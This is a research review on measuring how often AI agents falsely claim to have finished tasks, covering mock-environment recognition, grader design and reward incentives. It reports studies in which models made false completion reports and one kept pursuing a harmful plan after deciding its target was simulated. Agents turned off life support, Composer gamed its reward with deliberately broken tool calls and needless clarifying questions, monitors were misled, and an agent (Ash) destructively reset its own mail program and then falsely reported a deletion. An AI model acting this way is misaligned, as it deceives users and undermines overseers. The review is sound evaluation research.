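Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model said and what it did in a separate incident involving Mythos 5. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the person it was targeting was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. After about four edits, the model usually answered correctly when asked about this. But even after 16 edits, it continued with its harmful plan in every run they observed.

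The model's stated reasons for concluding that the person was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the person was an AI agent because their project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which any programmer who uses such an assistant might have. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on.

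In the habitat experiment, recognition did not predict what agents did either. Habdank compared two sets of six runs with Grok 4.7. Five of the six agents in each set had called the habitat a simulation before they received messages arguing against keeping the crew alive. All six agents switched off life support when their instructions described the source of the messages as trusted, and none did when the instructions described it as a peer. The samples are small, but any effect of recognition was clearly weaker than the effect of how the source was described.

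### A stated belief about a mock is also a claim

An agent's statements that "this payment service is only a mock" and that "the refund has been issued" deserve the same treatment, because both are evidence supplied by the agent. The grader usually knows whether the service was a mock, so it can easily check whether the first statement is true. It is much harder to establish whether the agent believed that statement, or whether the belief explains what the agent did.

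This matters most when a language model does the grading. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read an agent's reasoning after a run, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and the harm was not real. A judge could make a similar mistake if an agent skips a refund, reports that it issued one, and writes in its reasoning that the shop is obviously a test. The judge might excuse the false report, even though nothing in the agent's instructions allowed a pretend refund.

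To avoid this, the software that runs the test should identify the mock services for the judge, and the judge should compare the report with the records whatever the agent says about the services. For actions, Järviniemi and colleagues similarly recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, partly because some models also say this in real use.

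Anthropic's methods are a good start for testing whether the stated belief is sincere. A developer can ask a fresh copy of the model, with no task to finish, to judge the same evidence. The developer can also change the evidence and see whether the agent's actions change with its words. Anthropic also tried interpretability tools, which look for concepts in a model's internal activity. In 19 per cent of the steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one of these tools detected a signal that they were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce made-up explanations.

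An agent's silence about a mock is no more reliable than its explicit claims. An agent that never mentions a mock may not have noticed it, or may have noticed and not written it down. A grader that removes every run in which the agent voices suspicion, and treats the rest as unaffected, will probably keep some runs in which the agent knew the service was a mock.

### Making mocks harder to recognise

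One way to make tests harder for agents to recognise is to build them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between OpenAI's users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next response. Almost everything the new model saw therefore came from real users.

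They compared these simulated deployments with real use and with traditional tests on three measures for GPT-5.2: how often a separate copy of the model classified a record as a test, how often the model's reasoning included a statement that it was in an alignment test, and how often the model reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or scoring it, which they call metagaming.

| Measure | Real use | Traditional tests |
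|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classified the record as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model said it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The rates in simulated deployments were all within 2.6 times those in real use. This is a large improvement over traditional tests, which were often easy to identify from their format, even when their tools were realistic.

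A new model continuing a real conversation may make a tool call that the old model never made, and letting it act on live systems would defeat the purpose. Working with records of OpenAI employees' coding work, Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the reply. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past calls and replies, and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell real endings from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would give.

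A shop could use the same method for refunds. It could take real conversations up to the customer's request, let the new agent continue, and base the simulated replies on Stripe's past responses. Read-only access would let the simulator look up an order without paying anyone.

A test can give inaccurate results even when the model rarely recognises it as a test. One behaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 20 times the prediction. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the test setup and the live product. Calculator hacking is particularly relevant to grading claims because it misleads the user about what the model did.

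Developers without such records can ask the model what looks fake. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in Petri for *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. Before each message or tool reply reaches the agent, a copy of the agent's model criticises drafts of it, the simulator revises them, and the copy picks the version that seems most like real use. In the main experiments, the simulator wrote four drafts each time and revised each one twice.

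Realism was measured by showing the tested model a simulated record and a real one and asking which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the simulated one half the time.

| Model | Simulated record chosen, before | Simulated record chosen, after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

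The models also voiced less suspicion during the tests, although GPT-5.5 had rarely voiced any to begin with. All four could still usually identify the simulation when asked, so the method reduced how often models mentioned a test more than it reduced their ability to recognise one.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the agent inside the software that real users run it in, such as Claude Code. This made coding tests look more realistic to the models but did not reduce how often they voiced suspicion. Evaluators need to measure both perceived realism and voiced suspicion, since either can improve without the other.

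Revising the tests to make the mocks more convincing tended to move them away from the behaviour they were supposed to examine, because the most suspicious moment in a test is often the one that matters. A receipt that the model accepts as real may still differ from the one Stripe sends, so this method cannot replace comparing the mock's replies with recorded ones.

### How recognition could distort an honesty score

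Recognising a mock service could make an agent look more honest than it is. If the agent suspects that a declined refund is a test of whether it fabricates results, it may check the result twice and report the failure carefully, which it might not do for a real customer. Recognition could also make the agent look less honest than it is. If it thinks no customer is waiting for the money, it may see no harm in writing "refund issued" without checking.

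If an agent recognises the mock, a test could greatly misstate how often it makes false reports. Suppose it makes them in 4 per cent of real runs and recognises the mock in 75 per cent of test runs, behaving as it would in real use in the other 25 per cent. If recognition reduces false reports to 1 per cent, the measured rate will be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75 per cent, and the shop will underestimate the problem by more than half. If recognition raises them to 8 per cent, the measured rate will be 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7 per cent, and the shop will overestimate the problem by three quarters.

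Recognising a mock service could also change which agent looks best. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer models took fewer harmful actions than Mythos 5 but were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had improved or had become better at noticing tests. Comparing two agents' honesty on a mock service would raise the same problem if one agent recognised the mock more often.

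None of the studies described here measures how honestly agents report when they recognise a mock compared with when they don't. Four of them come close:

- Habdank found that some agents' reports claimed readings that they had never taken. Three GPT-5.6 runs reported a failed reading that does not appear in the tool record. The study does not compare these errors between agents that recognised the simulation and agents that did not, and GPT-5.6's reasoning is missing.
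- Slocum and colleagues recorded agents' guesses about what the test was for, but not the effect of those guesses on their reports.
- Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues studied a simulated operator who answered every question with the same automated message. In 10 scenarios chosen because they often led to misconduct, GPT-6 Astra treated this message as permission in 44 per cent of runs, sometimes after noting that it was probably automated. An agent that then reported "the operator approved it" would be making a false claim, but the study measured what Astra did next, not what it reported.
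- Ahlqvist and colleagues found more misreporting when they made tests more realistic.

The last result is the closest to a direct measurement, and at first seems to support the idea that suspicion makes agents more careful. Ahlqvist and colleagues grouped several behaviours that long tasks make easier, including false reports and skipped approval steps. The number of Opus 4.8 runs with a high score for at least one of these behaviours rose from 5 to 14, out of nearly 150. In one run, the model told a director that a notice had gone to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. In another, it reported replying to someone but had made no tool call.

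The realistic tests were also longer and gave the agents more to do. The share of Opus 4.8 runs that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 6 to 46 per cent. Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute the misreporting to these longer, richer tasks, which gave the model more opportunities to claim work it had not done. GPT-5.5's tests became longer still, but in the transcripts the researchers read, it reported its tool use literally. The experiment therefore cannot show whether recognising a test affects honesty.

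The studies of harmful actions cannot fill the gap either. An agent might act recklessly on a mock service because it thinks nobody can be hurt, yet report accurately because a real person will read the report. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude took harmful actions but never tried to conceal the evidence. An agent could also issue every refund correctly but report carelessly because it assumes nobody will rely on its reports.

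A direct experiment would be fairly simple. A grader could randomly assign each run to one of three versions of a mock payment service, with the same tasks and faults in each. The first version would look as realistic as possible, the second would contain placeholder names and old dates, and the third would include a plain statement that it is a mock. The grader would compare each report with the mock's records, then ask the agent whether it had thought the service was real, to check that the clues had worked.

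Random assignment matters because an attentive agent may both notice more clues that a service is a mock and make fewer mistakes in its reports. Comparing runs that mention a mock with runs that don't could therefore make recognition seem to improve honesty even if it has no effect. The grader should also accept a report such as "the refund shows as processed, but this looks like a test system", which is more accurate than saying only that the customer has been refunded.

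To separate mock recognition from evaluation awareness, the grader could also tell half of the agents in each version that someone will check their reports. Each group would need about as many runs as each group in a comparison of mocks with real services, but runs on a mock would have no payment fees.

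## How often are false claims of completion made, and what catches them?

A shop that cannot trace every refund to the customer's bank needs to know how often its agent's reports are false, and whether a grader that reads only the transcript would catch the false ones. Developers of transcript judges think a careful reader often can catch them. But Advani argues that language-model judges mistake confident wording for success, and that high-stakes uses require comparing the agent's actions directly with the state of the environment.

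### Failed tasks that agents reported as done

Advani collected 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-Bench's public leaderboard. The runs came from eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark's check of the final database marked 1,730 of them as failures.

A program then searched the agent's last message in each failed run for phrases claiming completion, such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and phrases admitting failure or handing the task over, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". It counted a message with only the first kind as a false success, one with only the second kind as an honest failure, and one with both or neither as ambiguous.

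| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of failed runs. Most runs succeeded, so false successes made up only about 10 per cent of all airline and retail runs.

A person who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with the program's label on 91.5 per cent of them. But the program labels a run a false success if the agent uses a phrase that suggests completion and the task as a whole failed. Suppose an agent issues a refund correctly, changes the wrong address, and reports only that the refund "has been processed". The run counts as a false success even though the agent's statement is true. The method also ignores successful runs, in which an agent may still misdescribe part of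 what it did.

The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. Advani read that model's reasoning and found arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

The rate may be low in telecom because the simulated customer can also use tools and check the result, which might discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain where the customer can do this, it produced just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ in other ways. The rate may also be low because agents end those conversations in different words.

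The highest rate comes from AppWorld, where agents finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agents recorded 75.8 per cent as "success". This figure covers only two agent designs, because Advani left out two others that never recorded a failure. The two included designs recorded "success" 2,014 times, and about 71 per cent of those reports were false.

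These figures are weak evidence about current agents, because the models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are far weaker than the models companies use now.

### Language-model judges and word counts

Advani used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well graders detect false successes. AUROC is the probability that a grader gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with a tie counting as half. A perfect grader scores 1 and a grader that guesses scores 0.5.

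Five language models judged whether the agent had completed the task in each of a sample of 295 τ²-Bench runs, and rated their confidence. Advani tried five sets of instructions, such as giving the judge a checklist, asking it to go through the run turn by turn, or hiding everything the agent wrote. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed.

Three of the judges also tried the task with its full specification, including the list of expected actions, but this did not help, and the best score was 0.63. In τ²-Bench, the starting database and the calls determine the final database, so a perfect reader with the log and the specification could usually have worked out whether a run had succeeded. The low scores therefore show that these judges usually had enough evidence but used it badly. For a refund that fails at the bank, the evidence would be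 missing.

Confident wording seems to be part of the reason. Advani compared false successes with honest failures. The agent had failed in both groups, but three of the judges rated the runs with completion phrases as more complete, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A much simpler program did better. It counts words and pairs of words in the transcript and learns from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data and took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

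This detector had some advantage in the test, because every false success contained a completion phrase by definition and true successes did not have to. Advani checked for this by removing the 30 most useful words and phrases, which barely changed the result. In an easier test, leaving out the closing message lowered the AUROC only from 0.93 to 0.92, so there were clues throughout the conversation.

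The detector still cannot establish whether a particular refund happened. It learns which conversations resemble past failures, and those failures were identified from the benchmark's database. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. A similar program's AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.79 and 0.83 after training on 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain.

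Advani proposes using the detector to choose runs for people to review. Flagging the most suspicious 10 per cent of runs caught 72 per cent of the false successes, and half of the flags were false alarms. The best judge caught 13 per cent at the same setting, but the published figures imply that false successes made up about 45 per cent of its test runs, compared with about 7 per cent of the detector's. Even a perfect judge could therefore have caught only about 22 per cent of them by flagging one run in ten. AUROC is a fairer basis for comparing the two because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

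On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54 and the detector 0.95 at telling false successes from honest failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so a perfect judge of completion would have answered "not completed" every time and scored 0.5. The agent's recorded status already separates the two groups, so a detector that does the same is of little use to a grader. A grader needs to know which of the runs marked "success" really succeeded.

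The case against judges is therefore weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. It rests on the τ²-Bench test, and newer models have since overtaken most of the judges used there. By contrast, Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier rarely passed web runs that people had marked as failures. A judge asked only whether a conversation looks complete grades poorly, but there are better procedures for reading a transcript.

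### Transcripts that look finished

A larger set of failures shows how little the usual signs of completion prove. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, researchers took 79,853 failed runs by 12 models on simulated business tasks and applied three increasingly strict tests to the transcripts:

| Test | Failed runs that passed |
|---|---|
| The agent ended cleanly, with a final message that asked no question | 84.86% |
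| It also made at least one call that changes records | 80.88% |
| The last tool reply also contained no explicit error | 67.24% |

The same models succeeded in 41,827 other runs. Even if the strictest test accepted all of them, 56 per cent of the runs it accepted would be failures.

Comparing the final database with the expected one showed a wrong value in 78 per cent of the failed runs, an unwanted extra change in 43 per cent, and a missing change in 25 per cent. In the shop, these errors could be a refund of 400 dollars instead of 40, a second refund, and no refund at all. In the first two cases, the transcript would show a successful call to the refund tool.

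A grader that reads only transcripts therefore has to do more than find a successful call. It might catch the 400-dollar refund without looking at the database if it compared the amount in the call with the customer's order and the shop's rules. The three tests were deliberately simple, so the experiment does not show how many failures a more careful grader would have missed.

These percentages also do not measure false claims, because the benchmark ignores the agent's final message in 477 of the 507 tasks. Some agents that ended cleanly may have told the customer that they could not finish.

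### Failures that the tool does not announce

An agent can report honestly only if it notices that something has failed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a tool gives no clear sign of failure. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of an invented account. The model had to call the tool, which always returned something unusable.

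The benchmark has 1,024 questions across 16 invented business systems. The main results use the 688 questions that the tool, as described to the model, should have been able to answer. A response counted as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or if it declined to answer and invented a reason, such as a privacy policy. When the model's instructions told it to base its answer on the tool's reply, 14.10 per cent of responses were dishonest. The rate depended almost entirely on the kind of failure:

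| What the tool returned | Marked as | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| The value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | OK | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | OK | 18.6% |
| A reply without the field requested | OK | 14.0% |
| An empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0.0% |

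Sethi and colleagues reduced the overall rate to 0.87 per cent by adding a short passage to the model's instructions. It listed what counted as a failure and required the model to write a line before answering, stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". Telling the model to check the reply, without specifying how to report a failure, left the rate at 6.54 per cent. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks they examined includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

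A grader can also check the status line automatically. When the model wrote "FAILED", its answer was honest more than 99 per cent of the time. When it left the line out, it fabricated an answer nearly half the time. But a tool failed in every question, so the experiment does not show how often the model would write "FAILED" after a successful lookup.

Telling agents to report failure can lead them to give up too early. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) gave agents software-project tasks and made some of their tool calls fail. Some agents received a message that listed the unfinished steps and told them to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. With GPT-4o mini, agents given this message failed in 20 cases where matching agents given a neutral message succeeded. All 20 failures followed a temporary limit on the number of requests. The agents honestly reported that the work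 was incomplete, but they had stopped when waiting and trying again could have worked.

The perfect record on announced errors does not extend to every kind of task. In Guo, Liu and colleagues' experiments on missing evidence, agents that still had to hand in finished work often hid the failure of a broken file-reading tool. Sethi and colleagues asked for one value at a time, mostly from one model, and used a judge from the same model family.

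A shop should therefore make failures explicit before they reach the agent. Sethi and colleagues suggest that the software around a tool could turn an empty or redacted reply into an error. This would help an agent that looks up a refund's status and receives a blank field, but not with a refund that fails later at the bank.

### False claims on the telephone

*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 voice agents for false spoken claims in 3,300 telephone calls with simulated customers of a fictional bank. The agents could freeze, cancel, activate or replace a card, using tools that operated on a real database. A language-model judge compared what each agent said with its tool calls and the records those calls returned.

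The judge marked 1,290 criteria as failed. From its written explanations, the researchers identified at least 27 cases in which an agent's words and actions did not match. These came from 10 of the 11 agents:

- In 14 cases, no tool result supported the claim.
- In four, a tool result contradicted it.
- In nine, the agent announced a change too early or misdescribed the existing records.

One agent told the caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one. The log contained one request for a replacement and no cancellation.

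The 27 cases are 2.1 per cent of the failed criteria. This is not directly comparable with Advani's 45 to 47 per cent of failed runs, which covers every failed run whose last message claimed completion. Meyer and colleagues' figure is a minimum because they counted a case only if the judge had happened to describe the mismatch, and only seven of the 27 came from criteria that directly required a truthful account.

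The judge received the records the tools returned, but nobody queried the database separately after the call. Meyer and colleagues also had no human verdicts to test the judge against, so they cannot estimate how many false claims it missed.

### When the transcript is enough

Some claims can be checked from the agent's log alone. When an agent says it has read a file, the log shows whether text from that file reached it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to measure false claims by 12 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

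Researchers asked agents to review every file in a collection, for example to audit the security of a billing program or to check a set of mathematical proofs. The files all fitted within each model's reading limit, and all the tools worked. Software counted a file as read if the agent, or a helper agent it had started, received even one line unique to that file.

In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent did not reach every file. A language model then compared the agent's report with the software's list of files:

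| What the agent did after an incomplete review | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| Claimed explicitly to have reviewed everything | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Counting only explicit lies would give a misleading picture of some models. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 10 per cent of its incomplete runs, but failed to mention the gap in its report in another 66 per cent. Claude Opus 5 always said whether its review was complete, and falsely claimed that it was in 59 per cent of its incomplete runs.

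Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file. Agents covered more files when they were required to use helpers, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

This is a good design for a grader because software establishes whether the work took place, and the language model only has to interpret the agent's claim. Smyth and colleagues' rule is also lenient, since it would accept an agent's claim to have covered a long file even if the agent had read only one line.

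A shop could use the same method to check whether its agent opened the refund policy or looked up the right order. Reading a file is complete once its text reaches the agent, so the log covers the whole action, but it cannot cover the whole of a refund.

### False reports in live use

In February 2026, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in agents with real email accounts. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes the results. In one case, a researcher told an agent called Ash a secret and later asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After asking for confirmation, it reset its own email program, lost access to its mailbox and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then opened the mail provider's website and found the email still there.

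A grader that inspected only the agent's computer could have accepted this report, because the local mail setup had disappeared.

When a researcher asked another agent for every email from a 12-hour period, it listed six, then 18 when asked to cross-check. The second list was complete, but the researchers knew this only because they could compare it with the mailbox. Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures and did not try to estimate how common they are.

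The best source for a rate from ordinary use is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research organisation Transluce. Transluce studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 per cent. Some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. The figure covers all sessions, not only failed ones, and leaves out milder exaggerations, so the rate among failed tasks could be much higher.

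### From benchmark rates to real refunds

The controlled studies give such different rates largely because they count different things:

| Study | What the rate counts | Rate | How the researchers knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline and retail | Failed runs whose last message claimed completion | 45–47% | The final database |
| Advani, AppWorld | Failed runs that recorded "success" | 75.8% | Tests of the final state |
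| Sethi and colleagues | Unusable tool replies followed by an unsupported value or a false excuse | 14.10% | They wrote the replies |
| Meyer and colleagues | Failed criteria with an explicit false claim | At least 2.1% | Tool calls and returned records |
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews that the agent called complete | 52.8% | Text that reached the agent |

In each of these studies, the researchers could find out what had happened because they owned the database, wrote the tool's replies or held a complete log. Transluce studied real sessions, but coding work leaves much of its evidence in files and logs. Nobody has measured how often agents make false claims about effects that the researchers could not observe, so applying any of these rates to a real bank or a customer's mailbox is an extrapolation.

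The number of false reports also depends on how often the action fails. Suppose 20 of a shop's 1,000 refunds fail. If the agent reports success in 45 per cent of those cases, as in the airline tasks, it makes nine false reports. At the telecom rate of 3 per cent, it would usually make one or none. Benchmark tasks are much harder than most refunds, and agents may behave differently when a simple task fails.

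If the 20 refunds fail after Stripe has accepted them, anywhere from none to 20 of the agent's reports could be false, depending on how many say that the customer has the money rather than that Stripe accepted the refund.

Rare failures also make a detector less useful. If nine reports in 1,000 were false, a detector with the same error rates as Advani's would catch six or seven of them and wrongly flag about 53 true ones, so only one flag in nine would be right. The detector could still be worth using if each check means asking a bank to trace a payment, because the shop would trace about 60 refunds instead of 1,000, though it would miss two or three false reports.

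The shop would first have to adapt the detector to its own conversations, which took 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind in Advani's tests. At nine false reports per 1,000 refunds, the shop would have to check the true outcome of roughly 5,600 to 11,000 refunds to find 50 to 100 false reports.

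## What should training reward when a claim cannot be checked?

A few false reports do limited damage in a live shop but more in training, because each one that earns a reward makes the next more likely.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has a model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. Suppose a refund tool is broken during all eight attempts at a task. In six attempts, the agent admits that no refund went out and earns 0. In the other two, it says "I have refunded the customer", and a grader that cannot check the claim gives it 1. The average is 0.25, so training reinforces only the two false reports, even if the model had no plan to deceive anyone.

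The US standards agency NIST calls the general problem "reward hacking", in which training converges on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains some deception by OpenAI's models in the same way, saying they may learn to trick "fallible graders" because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI's earlier model o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions it had not taken.

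### Four policies for an unchecked claim

When the records cannot show whether a claim is true, the trainer still has to choose a reward for the run. Accepting the claim produces the result described above.

Giving no reward to a run whose claim cannot be checked removes the incentive to make a false claim, but also the incentive to issue a real refund. If an honest admission also gets 0, all eight attempts score the same and give GRPO no training signal. In a task that mixes checkable and uncheckable work, the agent would learn to neglect the uncheckable part.

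If training leaves out runs whose claims cannot be checked, an agent that is about to fail gains by making its run impossible to grade. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how this happened at Cursor, which trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' sessions. Cursor at first discarded runs that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because those runs never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those runs as failures. A refund agent could similarly learn to send doubtful requests through a support chat that leaves no record.

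The remaining policy is to give partial reward when an agent honestly reports "I could not confirm this". The trainer needs a reliable way to recognise such a report. One option is the "FAILED" line that Sethi and colleagues instructed their model to write. The same instruction worked unchanged in three other agent frameworks.

Models can exploit rewards for caution. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward could not penalise code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues report that the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not changed the reward. OpenAI now tests its models for unnecessary requests for confirmation, which it classes as deceptive behaviour.

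### A simple model of the incentive

A simplified model shows how large the partial reward and the penalty need to be. It does not describe any company's actual training. An accepted claim of success earns 1, a claim the grader judges false earns −c, and an honest report of failure or doubt earns a partial reward h, between 0 and 1. The grader catches a false claim with probability q and wrongly flags a true one with probability f.

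If the refund failed, an agent that claims success can expect (1 − q) × 1 − q × c, which equals 1 − q(1 + c). Admitting the failure earns h. Honesty therefore pays at least as well when

q ≥ (1 − h) / (1 + c).

If the refund went through, an agent that reports this can expect 1 − f(1 + c). That is at least as good as pleading doubt when

f ≤ (1 − h) / (1 + c).

Both conditions contain the same threshold, so the trainer has to choose h and c to place it between f and q. With h = 0.2, the threshold depends on the penalty as follows:

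| Penalty c | Share of false claims the grader must catch, at least | Share of true claims it may wrongly flag, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 15 | 5% | 5% |

A larger penalty lets the trainer use a grader that misses more lies, but it also punishes honest agents more when the grader rejects a true claim. The Universal Verifier, for example, rarely passed failed web tasks but rejected about a third of successful ones. If it made the same errors on claims, a penalty of 1 would satisfy both conditions. With a penalty of 3, an agent that had done its job would earn more by saying it was unsure than by reporting success.

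Raising h also lowers the threshold. At h = 0.8 and c = 1, the grader needs to catch only 10 per cent of false claims, but the agent earns at most 0.2 more for finishing the task than for giving up. If it gets h even without trying, it may learn not to try. A trainer can reduce this risk by giving h only when the log shows that the agent requested the refund and then looked it up.

The model so far applies to an agent that knows whether its refund worked. If the agent is unsure and the grader always finds the truth, claiming success is the better choice only when the agent's confidence that the refund worked is at least (h + c) / (1 + c). With h = 0.2, that threshold is 60 per cent when the penalty c is 1 and 80 per cent when it is 3.

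Often neither the agent nor the grader can find out whether a customer received a refund. The best possible report is then "Stripe accepted the refund, but I cannot confirm that the customer has received it." That report should earn the full reward if Stripe's record shows that it accepted the refund. The partial reward is better reserved for agents that could not establish whether Stripe accepted it.

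### Checking only some of the runs

Suppose a bank will trace only 5 per cent of refunds and its records are perfect, so q = 0.05 and f = 0. If h = 0.2, an honest report scores at least as well as a false one only if 0.8 / (1 + c) is at most 0.05, so c must be at least 15.

Even that penalty only just deters an agent that is certain its refund failed. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of being right would still have an expected reward of 0.28 for claiming success, compared with 0.2 for admitting doubt. When the grader checks every claim, a penalty of 3 makes the agent admit doubt whenever it is less than 80 per cent sure. When the grader checks only 5 per cent of runs, the penalty must be 79 to have the same effect. If an auditor then misses a refund because it was issued as a reversal, the agent is penalised for a true claim and loses the equivalent of the reward from 79 successful runs.

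Economists have studied a similar problem since *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) described a contract in which only one party knows the outcome. A firm that has borrowed money knows how its project went, but the lender can find out only through a costly audit. Without an audit, the payment cannot depend on what the firm reports, because the firm would always report whatever let it pay least. The best contract with a fixed audit rule therefore looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a set amount if it can, and the lender audits only if the firm says it cannot.

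An agent gains by reporting a good outcome, so a grader with a limited budget should audit claims of success and accept admissions of failure without checking them, as long as an admission earns less reward than a success.

Townsend also showed that random audits can improve on the fixed rule, making one party better off without harming the other, because not every suspicious report has to be checked. But his model assumes that an audit always reveals the truth and that the informed party knows its own result. A bank trace may come close to meeting the first assumption, but an agent that has seen only Stripe's reply does not know the result of its own action.

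Unlike lenders, trainers can also ignore the unaudited cases. If a lottery selects 5 per cent of runs for audit before they start, the trainer can train the agent on those runs and discard the rest. The audits catch every false claim in the remaining data, so the large penalty becomes unnecessary. Composer's trick would not work here, because the agent cannot affect the lottery. However, 20,000 runs provide only 1,000 for training, so in practice the trainer would do better to run fewer tasks and check them all.

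### Experiments with "I don't know"

In experiments with exam questions and puzzles, researchers have varied the reward for expressing doubt and the penalty for errors. The grader knew every correct answer, and none of the tasks involved an external effect such as sending an email or making a payment.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" an amount that differed between runs. They tested each version on about 100 questions, with these results:

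| Reward for "I don't know" | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / don't know | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / don't know |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% |
| 0 | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% |
| 0.3 | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

The incentive model helps explain why the same reward improved one model and ruined the other. Before training, Granite got 46.8 per cent of the questions right, so answering everything earned it about −0.06 per question. Once "I don't know" earned 0, Granite could do better by never answering. Qwen got 67.5 per cent right and earned 0.35 per question by answering everything, so it had an incentive to keep answering when it was fairly sure. The reward for saying "I don't know" therefore has to suit the agent's ability, and a value that works early in training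 may be wrong later.

*TIAR* (2026) proposes adjusting the reward for "I don't know" to each question. The response earns 1 if all the model's attempts fail, 0 if half succeed, and −1 if all succeed. This would stop an agent from gaining reward by giving up on easy tasks. But the trainer has to know how many attempts succeeded, and that information is missing when the effect is a credit at a customer's bank.

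Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, kept the reward for abstaining at 0 and varied the penalty for wrong answers. They trained a small model on logic puzzles about who is lying. Without a penalty, it got about 15 per cent wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2 per cent wrong, and abstained on about 60 per cent of the hard puzzles and 10 per cent of the easy ones. With a penalty of 10, it at one point abstained on 97 per cent of the easy puzzles, but later recovered. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

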